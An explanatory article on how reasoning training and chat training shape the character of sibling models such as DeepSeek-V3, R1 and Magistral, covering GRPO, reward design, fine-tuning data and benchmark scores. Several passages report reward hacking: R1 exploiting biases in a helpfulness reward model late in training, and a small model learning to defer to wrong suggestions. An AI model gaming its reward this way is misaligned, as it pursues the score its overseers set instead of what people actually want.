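# Character differences between reasoning-trained and chat-trained versions of the same base model

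## Base models, chat training and reasoning training

Developers of large language models often train one base model in two ways, producing a chat model and a reasoning model. The chat model answers directly and in a manner that people tend to like. The reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and its training rewarded correct answers to checkable questions. DeepSeek made the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the same base. Alibaba's Qwen team has the reasoning model QwQ alongside its Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models, and Mistral has the reasoning model Magistral alongside its chat models.

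The reasoning-trained and chat-trained versions of a base model differ in more than their skill at mathematics. The reward for correct answers may not explain all the other differences, because a developer who builds a reasoning model almost always changes other things too, including the example responses the model imitates and the other rewards it receives. Finding the cause of any one difference therefore takes some work.

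The differences at issue are differences of character, meaning a model's stable habits of response: its tone, length, candour, deference, refusals and prose style. The word implies nothing about an inner life. Some examples:

- Length: asked for the capital of Peru, one model gives a word and another gives three paragraphs.
- Faithfulness hallucination: a summary of a news story supplies the mayor's first name, which the story never mentions. This counts even if the name is right.
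- Factual hallucination: a model states the wrong birth year for a chemist as plain fact.
- Abstention: asked what a stranger ate for breakfast, a model replies that it cannot know.
- Political censorship: a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, or recites the official line.
- Sycophancy: a user presents a hopeless business plan and the model admires it.
- Personality: one model is warm and chatty where another is dry.
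- Creative writing: every story a model writes about a lighthouse ends with the same twist.

### The base model

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this procedure reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The model learns to continue text like that in its training data rather than to follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

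A base model's training data can already include chatbot answers and worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its mathematical and programming text contained a good deal of worked reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instruction data and reasoning. A chatty or deliberative habit in a finished model may therefore predate post-training (all training that comes after pretraining). Two models from the same base both inherit the habit, and post-training can then strengthen it in one and weaken it in the other.

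### Chat training

The usual method for training a chat model comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 reworking of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to chosen responses. Contractors then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the chat model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm called PPO shifted the chat model towards higher-scoring responses.

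The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

A reward model stands in for human judges, who react to tone, length, hedging, flattery and layout as well as content. All of these can change the score, so chat training acts on character directly. It also matters whose judgement the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their forty contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Many later recipes use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but those preferences still come from particular people or a particular judge model.

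### Reasoning training

Outcome-based reasoning RL replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model receives a question with a known answer, writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and gets a reward if the final answer passes. Guo and colleagues describe DeepSeek's version, in which a program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the reference answer and awards 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. A format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between think tags. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. They also did not use reward models for the reasoning questions, because in large-scale RL the model being trained tends to find and exploit a reward model's mistakes.

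The reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its final answer. In the purest form of the method, developers apply RL directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with its experimental R1-Zero. More often, they begin with a cold start, a small round of SFT on example reasoning. Some add further SFT and RL afterwards, as DeepSeek did with R1. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's reasoning by applying SFT on its traces. The distilled model doesn't need to receive an outcome reward itself.

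### How GRPO turns a check into a lesson

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that many other developers have since adopted or modified. For each question the current model writes a group of G responses, and the checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of response i and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that response's advantage:

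$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four responses and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the first response more probable and the other three less probable.

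GRPO reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rare. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question for R1. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO tends to use far more responses per question than older methods because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same question.

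The full objective, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here ρ is the probability of response i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clipping removes any incentive to push this ratio far beyond 1 in a single update. The last term is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from a reference model. In principle this penalty protects old habits as well as skills, but in practice it can allow a lot of drift. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

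One detail matters a great deal for character. The checker judges only the final answer, but every token in the response receives the same advantage, as Wang and colleagues note. The joke in the second sentence gets the same push as the decisive line of algebra. (Variants of GRPO average over tokens differently, which has consequences for length.)

### Habits the reward does not score

Two responses that both end in the correct answer, 12, earn the same reward even if one is curt and the other opens with a compliment, expresses doubt twice and closes with an offer of further help. The reward does not depend on tone, manners or prose.

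Under this reward, a model never does better by abstaining than by guessing. If one of the three failures in the group of four had been "I don't know", it would have earned 0 and an advantage of −0.58, the same as a confident mistake. A lucky guess would have earned +1.

Still, a trait can change in training without any reward for it. A habit that happens to be commoner among correct responses gets reinforced along with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this effect its name and show that it follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that one can read off the text of a response, the equation comes down to

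$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where s is the amount of the trait in a response, T is its average across the model's responses, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. If training favours responses that have more of the trait, the average rises. The equation accounts for a change between two checkpoints and does not forecast the next one.

Soubki and colleagues trained a very small Qwen chat model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included someone else's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence on the model by the end of training. At 50%, one training run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. With four options,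 a random suggestion is right 25% of the time, so the model learned to defer only when suggestions were more accurate than chance. The experiment shows that a correctness reward can teach deference when deferring helps the model answer correctly, but ordinary mathematics problems seldom include a suggested answer.

There is also evidence that RL alone changes a model only slightly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the changes inside several models were small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features recovered around 80% of the benefit of RL. Earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had found that RL made a model's most frequent answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. This suggests that RL selects among responses the model could already give. That view is disputed,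 and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on both sides, including a study in which models after RL found solutions that the base model lacked. If the selection view is roughly right, a correctness reward should rearrange a model's existing habits more readily than it creates new ones. SFT, by contrast, can teach any style that its examples contain.

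### Four kinds of comparison

Sibling models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, are built from the same base model with different post-training. Because they share their pretraining, any difference between them must arise in post-training, but it may arise at any stage. Olmo 3's developers released the model as it stood after each stage, so the stages can be compared. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had each version answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The finished reasoning model, Think, kept 38% of the base model's variety and the finished chat model, Instruct, kept 34%, but the losses came at different stages. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in SFT on reasoning traces and regained 4% in RL, while Instruct lost a large part of its variety in DPO. A version trained only with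 RL, without SFT, kept 93%.

The training of Olmo Think and Olmo Instruct also overlaps. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and both models finished with outcome-based RL, so a "chat model" can also be trained with a reward for correct answers.

Parent and child models allow a tighter comparison. A developer trains a finished chat model further into a reasoning model, as Mistral did with Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral, so any change must come from the added training. However, the child also inherits traits from its parent. If the two are equally polite, we can conclude that the added training did not change politeness, but not what the same training would produce from a base model that had not already learned to be polite.

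A hybrid model can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights. Comparing its two modes isolates the effect of writing the trace, provided the developer did not train them to answer in different styles. Because both modes share the same weights, the comparison cannot show how reasoning training changed those weights. Karouzos and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving Olmo 3 Think an empty reasoning block, so that it answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tests, but the answers became no more varied on most tasks. The lack of variety therefore came mainly from the weights rather than the trace. They caution, however, that Think was not trained to answer this way.

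Comparing a distilled model with the chat model of the same base shows what imitation can pass on. If the distilled model has its teacher's quirk, then a model can pick up that quirk without any outcome reward of its own, though this doesn't show how the teacher acquired it. Olmo 3 Think was a distilled model at the end of its SFT stage, after training on about 2.3 million traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues think the small number of teachers helps explain why its answers became so similar to one another.

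### What else can differ

Extra SFT data is probably the most important confound. DeepSeek-R1's main SFT round had about 800,000 examples, of which about 200,000 were unrelated to reasoning and covered writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. Guo and colleagues took some of these from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. If R1 answers politely, that may be due more to these examples than to any reward. Its answers may also resemble V3's because both models were trained on some of the same examples.

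Developers can add preference rewards late in training. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps of R1's final RL stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 therefore learned from preference rewards as well as correctness, although people often discuss it as if it learned from correctness alone.

A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens before it answers the user, and in that text it can catch a mistake or reason its way into one. Researchers have to decide whether to score this reasoning trace or only the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces before measuring anything, so their study measures something different from one that includes them.

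Sampling settings affect how a model sounds. The main one, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the recommended value for the Olmo base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature for every model may take one outside its normal range. Using each developer's recommended setting tests the models as people use them, but adds another difference between them.

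A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer or website places ahead of the user's message. It can set a tone, a length or a list of forbidden subjects without any training, so the same model may behave differently in a company's app and on a researcher's own machine. Reasoning models can also be sensitive to the rest of the prompt. Guo and colleagues found that putting worked examples before the question consistently made R1 perform worse, and they advise users to describe only the problem and the output format. A test that gives R1 and its chat-trained counterpart the same worked examples therefore puts R1 at a disadvantage.

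## DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1: how each training stage changed behaviour

DeepSeek made three models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a chat model. R1-Zero went straight from the base model into reinforcement learning (RL). R1, the reasoning model intended for public use, went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and two of RL. The team published R1's test scores after each round and a fairly candid account of how it prepared the data, so readers can tell roughly where R1's manner came from. The reward for correct answers seems to explain much of the self-checking. Most of the rest came from edited examples and preference rewards.

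### R1-Zero: rewards for accuracy and format only

Of the models in this family, R1-Zero comes closest to being trained on a correctness reward alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team put every training question in a short template describing an assistant that first thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. The reward gave equal weight to an accuracy score and a format score. The team deliberately put no other constraint on what the model wrote. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

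Its vocabulary changed as well. Three experts drew up a list of ten words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the count of these words had risen five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000.

Longer responses contain more of every word, so length alone may account for part of the rise in "wait". The team also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, close to when use of "wait" rose sharply. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The higher limit may have contributed to the rise, since a model that is about to run out of tokens gains little by starting again.

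The model might also have picked up the habit from reasoning traces on the web. To test whether RL needs such material, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model on the market. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the chat-trained version, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. So the gain in skill doesn't depend on text from earlier reasoning models, but the scores don't show whether the verbal habits do.

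R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its traces or to avoid first-person pronouns altogether, probably because the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics, which is usually written that way. However, an intermediate version used "I" in the trace that DeepSeek made famous, where it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

R1-Zero also sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one trace. The team attributes this to the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. The reward did nothing to discourage the switching, because the checker read only the final answer. The traces were hard to read in other ways too, and the response after them often gave only the result.

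IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a summary in XML with fewer than four sentences. V3-Base scored 58.6% on it and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. Thousands of steps of reward for correct answers apparently made the model worse at following instructions unrelated to correctness.

### The cold start: giving the trace a voice

R1's training began with a fresh copy of V3-Base and a few thousand examples of reasoning. The team describes its motive as "primarily product-driven", saying that users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like a person thinking in the first person.

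The cold-start examples came from R1-Zero's output. The team sampled several traces for each question, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. The team preferred traces that began by making sense of the problem and went on to reflect and verify, so the examples also taught the model to check its work.

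V3 polished both the traces and the answers, but its instructions for the answers were quite different from the annotators' brief for the traces. The answers had to be clean and concise, with well-formatted mathematics, no colloquial language and no steps that weren't in the trace. R1's rambling traces and tidy answers therefore follow the instructions given for each.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of R1's traces, includes an example of the effect. The question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half as many of white. In its trace, R1 writes that it is "not super confident with these kinds of problems", reaches the answer of three within a few lines, and then reconsiders several times whether "half that much" could mean something else. Its answer to the user is a short numbered list that expresses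 no doubt. R1 can solve olympiad problems, so its hesitation over this sum is a matter of style, which came at least partly from the annotators.

Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-like reasoning may owe a good deal to data curation and SFT, not just to the model rediscovering how people think. DeepSeek's team goes further, writing that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and conceding that these patterns may lead users to trust the model too much. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team responded to peer reviewers by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying what data it had used.

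Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which assesses what the company has disclosed, found no information on the instructions that DeepSeek gives to people who write or edit data. Outsiders know that annotators made the traces conversational, but not what they were told to aim for, including whether anyone asked for self-doubt.

The cold start may also have taught R1 to be brief with easy questions. The team had V3 write short traces for sums such as 1 + 1, using worked examples only a few sentences long. The finished model uses under 100 tokens on such questions. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this brevity as something the model learned in order to succeed at harder questions, but the model had also seen examples of it in the cold-start data.

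### A reward for keeping to one language

The next round was RL on reasoning questions, much as for R1-Zero, with one addition. To stop the traces from mixing languages, the team added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

This term looks too weak to matter beside correctness. If the question is in English, a correct trace that is only 60% English earns 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for language, for a total of 1.6. A wrong answer written entirely in English earns a total of 1, all of it for language.

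On easy questions, however, GRPO makes the language reward far more powerful. For example, if four responses are all correct, each would have an advantage of zero without the language reward. If three are entirely in English and the fourth is 90% in English, the language reward makes their rewards differ by 0.1, and GRPO magnifies that gap when it divides by the standard deviation. The three English responses get an advantage of about +0.58 and the mixed one gets −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer of the four. A small reward for style can therefore have a strong effect on training when the model already answers the question correctly.

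DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had distilled from R1. Language consistency steadily deteriorated during RL without the reward but held with it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, while programming scores fell slightly. The team accepted the drop because people find the resulting output easier to read.

This is good evidence that outcome-based RL can change a trait that nobody rewards, but it doesn't show why the trait changed. Perhaps mixed-language traces were slightly more often correct, which would make this a case of the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. The small drop in programming performance fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that any extra demand on the model makes it worse at the main task.

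### 800,000 examples and a return to the base model

R1's four rounds of training were split across two copies of V3-Base. After the first round of RL, the team used the resulting model to write training examples. The second round of SFT then started again from V3-Base, as both *DeepSeek-R1* and Marjanović and colleagues state. The first round of RL therefore affected the finished R1 only through those examples, and any change in the weights that didn't affect the sampled text was lost.

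To collect about 600,000 reasoning examples, the team sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. Where no simple rule could check an answer, the team used V3 to compare it with the reference answer. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. At this stage, R1 was in effect distilled from the filtered outputs of a predecessor that the team discarded.

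About 200,000 of the examples cover everyday tasks such as writing and translation, and some of these are shared with V3. They make up 22% of the set by the team's more exact count but only about 6% of its tokens, because they average about 1,400 tokens each, compared with 6,000 to 7,500 for mathematics and programming. Nearly all the examples in the set are single exchanges, and the team suspects that this limits R1 in longer conversations.

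Many of these everyday tasks had no reasoning trace to begin with, so for some of them the team prompted V3 to write one. (A greeting such as "hello" got none.) The team had three principles for the style of these traces:

- Paragraphs should be short.
- The tone should be conversational and natural, without technical formatting such as Markdown.
- The trace should begin with the user: who they are, what situation they are in and what they need, including "unstated needs that may lie beneath the surface" of the request.

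The team calls the third principle the most important. In a published example, the user wants a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace opens with "Okay, I need to help the user" and covers theme, suspense and rhyme scheme before the first line of verse. Readers of R1's traces often remark on how attentively it considers what the user really wants. DeepSeek explicitly asked for that, V3 wrote the first examples, and human annotators checked them. The team reports that the artificial traces also helped the model interpret requests more precisely, especially constraints on format.

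DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train the R1-Distill models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained with SFT alone. Researchers often use them in place of R1 in experiments because they take less compute to run. They learned from R1's engineered traces but never went through the final round of RL described below, so they are a poor guide to anything R1 acquired in that round.

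### R1-style data in V3's own training

Data also passed from R1 to V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an SFT set of 1.5 million examples. The team used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to help generate the examples for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles. This must have been an earlier version, because the released R1 was trained with data and judgements from V3.

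The internal R1 model's answers were accurate, but the team complained of overthinking, poor formatting and excessive length, and did not want V3 to pick up these habits. So for each subject it first trained an expert model on two versions of every problem, one with an ordinary response and one with an R1 response preceded by a system prompt asking for reflection and verification. RL then blended the two styles until the expert model used R1's methods without the system prompt. Finally, the team sampled the expert models' answers and kept the good ones to train V3.

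Some of the length still carried over to models trained on this data. When the team trained an older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, on it, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average response nearly doubled from 769 tokens to 1,510. Programming answers grew much less, from 718 to 783 tokens. For V3, the team chose settings meant to balance accuracy against length.

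V3 also went through RL with GRPO, with rewards that included automatic checks on mathematics and programming and a reward model for open-ended requests such as creative writing. Because V3 had some reasoning training, though less than R1, the differences between them may understate the effects of full reasoning training. Their similarities may also arise because each model learned from the other's output.

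DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the responses for V3's non-reasoning training examples, and human annotators checked them. R1's training then reused some of these examples. A turn of phrase that R1 and V3 share in casual conversation may therefore predate both models.

### What each stage did to the scores

DeepSeek tested R1 at every stage of training and called the unfinished versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. In two of the tests, GPT-4 Turbo judges which of two answers is better. AlpacaEval 2.0 has mostly easy requests, such as naming famous actors who started on Broadway, and adjusts its win rate for answer length. ArenaHard has harder requests from real users, many of them about programming or mathematics. In both tests, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final answer, not the reasoning trace. The scores below are percentages, all from *DeepSeek-R1*, and include the AIME as a measure of reasoning.

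| Model | How it was made | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | V3-Base + chat training | 86.1 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 39.2 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base + RL for accuracy and format | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base + cold start | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 + reasoning RL | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base + SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
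| R1 | Dev3 + RL, with preference rewards in the last 400 steps | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Only two models in the table were trained from the model in the row above: Dev2 from Dev1, and R1 from Dev3. R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev3 each started from V3-Base.

Dev1 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, which scored 58.6 on IF-Eval. Training on a few thousand edited examples raised that score to 71.7 for Dev1, while 10,400 steps of RL lowered it to 46.6 for R1-Zero. Dev1 also scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, though part of that gap may come from the judge not seeing the reasoning trace. R1-Zero tended to put all its working in the trace and give only a bare result as its answer, whereas the cold start had taught Dev1 to write a proper solution. A judge who never sees the trace would mark R1-Zero down even if its reasoning were excellent.

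The improvement in manners came with lower scores on some tests. Dev1 scored well below R1-Zero on the AIME, and even the finished R1 trailed R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science (71.5 against 75.8) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). Other abilities, including factual recall, also varied between stages.

The two RL steps give the clearest evidence of how the correctness reward affects a model's appeal. From Dev1 to Dev2, the rewards covered only reasoning and language consistency. The AIME score rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval rose modestly, from 50.1 to 55.8, but ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2 and IF-Eval hardly changed. From Dev3 to R1, the AIME score rose by less than two points, while AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. That last round had 1,700 steps, and the team added general requests and preference rewards only for the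 final 400.

Reasoning rewards alone did little for these two scores between Dev1 and Dev2, so the last 400 steps probably caused the jump. This is uncertain because DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began. DeepSeek also introduced general requests at the same time as those rewards, so practice on everyday questions may itself have raised the scores.

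R1 comfortably beats V3 on both preference tests, but it pulled ahead only in its last round of training. Dev3 already reasoned about as well as the finished R1 and scored below V3 on both tests, so reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain R1's lead. *DeepSeek-R1* credits better reasoning for R1's higher ArenaHard score, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in that score from Dev1 to Dev2, when reasoning improved most. On IF-Eval, V3 led Dev3 by 8 points and the finished R1 by about 3.

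### The preference rewards and how the model exploited them

The helpfulness reward in those 400 steps came from a reward model trained on V3's judgments. The team showed V3 a request with two candidate responses and asked which was better, repeating this four times per pair and shuffling the order because language models tend to favour a response for its position. It averaged the verdicts and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also kept winners and losers similar in length across the whole set, so that the reward model would not learn simply to prefer longer answers.

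DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. R1 still gave more unsafe answers than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests without an external filter. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when an answer scored well, the trace before it was reinforced too.

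Some of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard probably comes from a better fit to the benchmark's grading criteria. V3 judged the 66,000 pairs using the ArenaHard judging prompt verbatim. Under that prompt, the judge first writes its own answer, then considers whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise, then weighs creativity, and then looks for missing information. R1 was therefore trained on a reward that encoded the benchmark's own criteria, though a different judge applied them.

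The prompt can't explain all of the gain, because AlpacaEval uses a different one and R1 gained even more there. But both tests use the same GPT-4 Turbo judge, and a model trained to score well with one language model may well score well with another. Human votes provide some evidence that people also like R1's answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in late January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. DeepSeek did not enter Dev3, so the votes can't show how much of R1's popularity came from the last stage.

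The team used the preference rewards only briefly because the model learned to exploit them. In the run the team describes, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept climbing while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The team attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which let the model in training find responses that score well but aren't what people want. The Codeforces decline shows that chasing the helpfulness score damaged reasoning, but it doesn't show what the high-scoring responses were like. They might have been flattering, heavily formatted, or padded in some way that the length-matching missed. The team also had to lower the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second round of RL, because the model became incoherent at higher settings.

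## Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral: reasoning training added to a chat model

DeepSeek-R1's training combined edited examples and preference rewards with rewards for correct answers, so its results can't show what a correctness reward alone does to a finished chat assistant. Mistral, a French AI company, came close to testing this with Magistral Medium, released in June 2025. It made the model by training its chat model Mistral Medium 3 further with RL on mathematics and programming problems. It didn't use a cold start, any other SFT on reasoning traces, or a reward model for human preferences.

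Mistral's tests suggest that reasoning training left Mistral Medium 3's other skills intact. The training's effect on character is less clear, because the tests did not cover tone, candour or deference.

### Where each Magistral model started

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Magistral Medium started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, the chat version. The training set had about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, all with answers that a program could check. None were requests for advice, a story or an opinion.

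Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, is a less clean case because any difference in voice from its chat parent may come from imitating Magistral Medium. The team also started from a finished chat model, Mistral Small 3 Instruct, but fine-tuned it on Medium's traces as a cold start before RL. Some of these traces were correct solutions from Medium's own RL run, and others were Medium's responses to public collections of prompts. General instruction data made up 10% of the examples, to preserve skills other than reasoning.

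There is also some doubt about which parent to compare it with. The paper names Mistral Small 3, but the model's download page, Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.0*, names Mistral Small 3.1.

The team also trained one version of the 24-billion-parameter model with SFT alone and another with RL alone. The two scored almost the same on the 2024 AIME, 65.4% and 65.8%. Because their skill was equal, comparing their manner would have separated the effect of imitation from the effect of the reward, but the team compared them only on mathematics, programming, science and general academic questions.

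### The reward in numbers

Magistral's reward has four parts, and a program computes them all:

- **Format:** 0.1 for a response with one pair of think tags and an answer in the required form. For mathematics, that means putting the final result in a box. A response that breaks the rules scores 0 and gets no further marking.
- **Correctness:** another 0.9 if the result matches the reference answer or the code passes all its tests.
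- **Length:** up to 0.1 off as the response approaches the maximum length.
- **Language:** another 0.1 if the question, the trace and the answer are all in the same language.

A correct response that meets every condition earns 1.1, and a wrong one earns 0.2. If the model answers a mathematics problem with "I don't know" instead of a boxed result, it breaks the format rule and earns 0, less than it would for a wrong guess.

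The team added the language reward because early runs without it often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, as R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. To train the model not to mix languages, the team translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. The finished model kept closely to the user's language, even for languages outside those six.

A chat model normally answers in one language. If the early runs started from chat models, as the final ones did, training for correct answers weakened a habit that users value. A gradual change in warmth or frankness would be much harder to notice than mixed languages.

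Mistral's version of GRPO gives small rewards for style less influence than DeepSeek's does. DeepSeek divides each response's gap from its group's mean reward by the standard deviation within that group, while Mistral divides it by the standard deviation across a large batch of responses to many questions. Suppose three responses to a question earn 1.1 each and the fourth is correct but mixes languages, earning 1.0. The fourth is 0.075 below the group's mean. If it were wrong, it would earn 0.2 and be 0.675 below the mean. Because Mistral divides both gaps by about the same number, the wrong answer counts nine times as heavily, whereas the two would count equally under DeepSeek's method. The team compared the two methods and found no significant difference in test scores or length, but did not report any effect on style.

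### Training without a KL penalty

Mistral removed GRPO's KL penalty, the term that discourages drift from a reference model. Rastogi and colleagues explain that the model drifts a long way even with the penalty, and that keeping a second copy of the model to measure the drift takes too much compute. They also found that the penalty mainly hindered training.

Without a KL penalty to help preserve Medium 3's manner, only clipping limited how far training could move the model. Clipping caps the change in each update, not the total drift over many updates. The team loosened it so that rare tokens could become common faster. With their upper setting of 0.28, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% before the incentive to raise it further disappears, and the next round starts from the new probability.

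### An instruction to be casual

During RL, the same system prompt came before every problem. It tells the model to draft its thoughts first and then write a succinct summary for the user. The instructions for the draft include "Be as casual and as long as you want", which the team says increased the model's entropy, or the randomness of its next-token choices. Higher entropy gives GRPO more varied responses to compare.

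Much of the casual voice in Magistral's traces therefore probably comes from the prompt. In one published example, a question about a molecular diagram, the trace opens with "Alright, I have this image" and, after finding the answer, continues with "But just to be sure, I should double check." Mistral got a conversational voice like R1's from a chat model, a system prompt and RL, without annotators. The double-checking also appeared without a cold start, although Medium 3 may have learned some of it in its earlier training.

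### Skills before and after RL

The scores below are percentages from Rastogi and colleagues. The earlier scores on the two image tests are calculated from the team's reported gains.

| Test | What it measures | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| IFEval, Mistral's version | Following explicit instructions | 86.8 | 87.4 |
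| Mistral's function-calling test | Using outside tools | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| MMMU | Academic questions with images | 65 | 70 |
| MMMU-Pro Vision | Harder questions shown as images | 40.1 | 52.1 |

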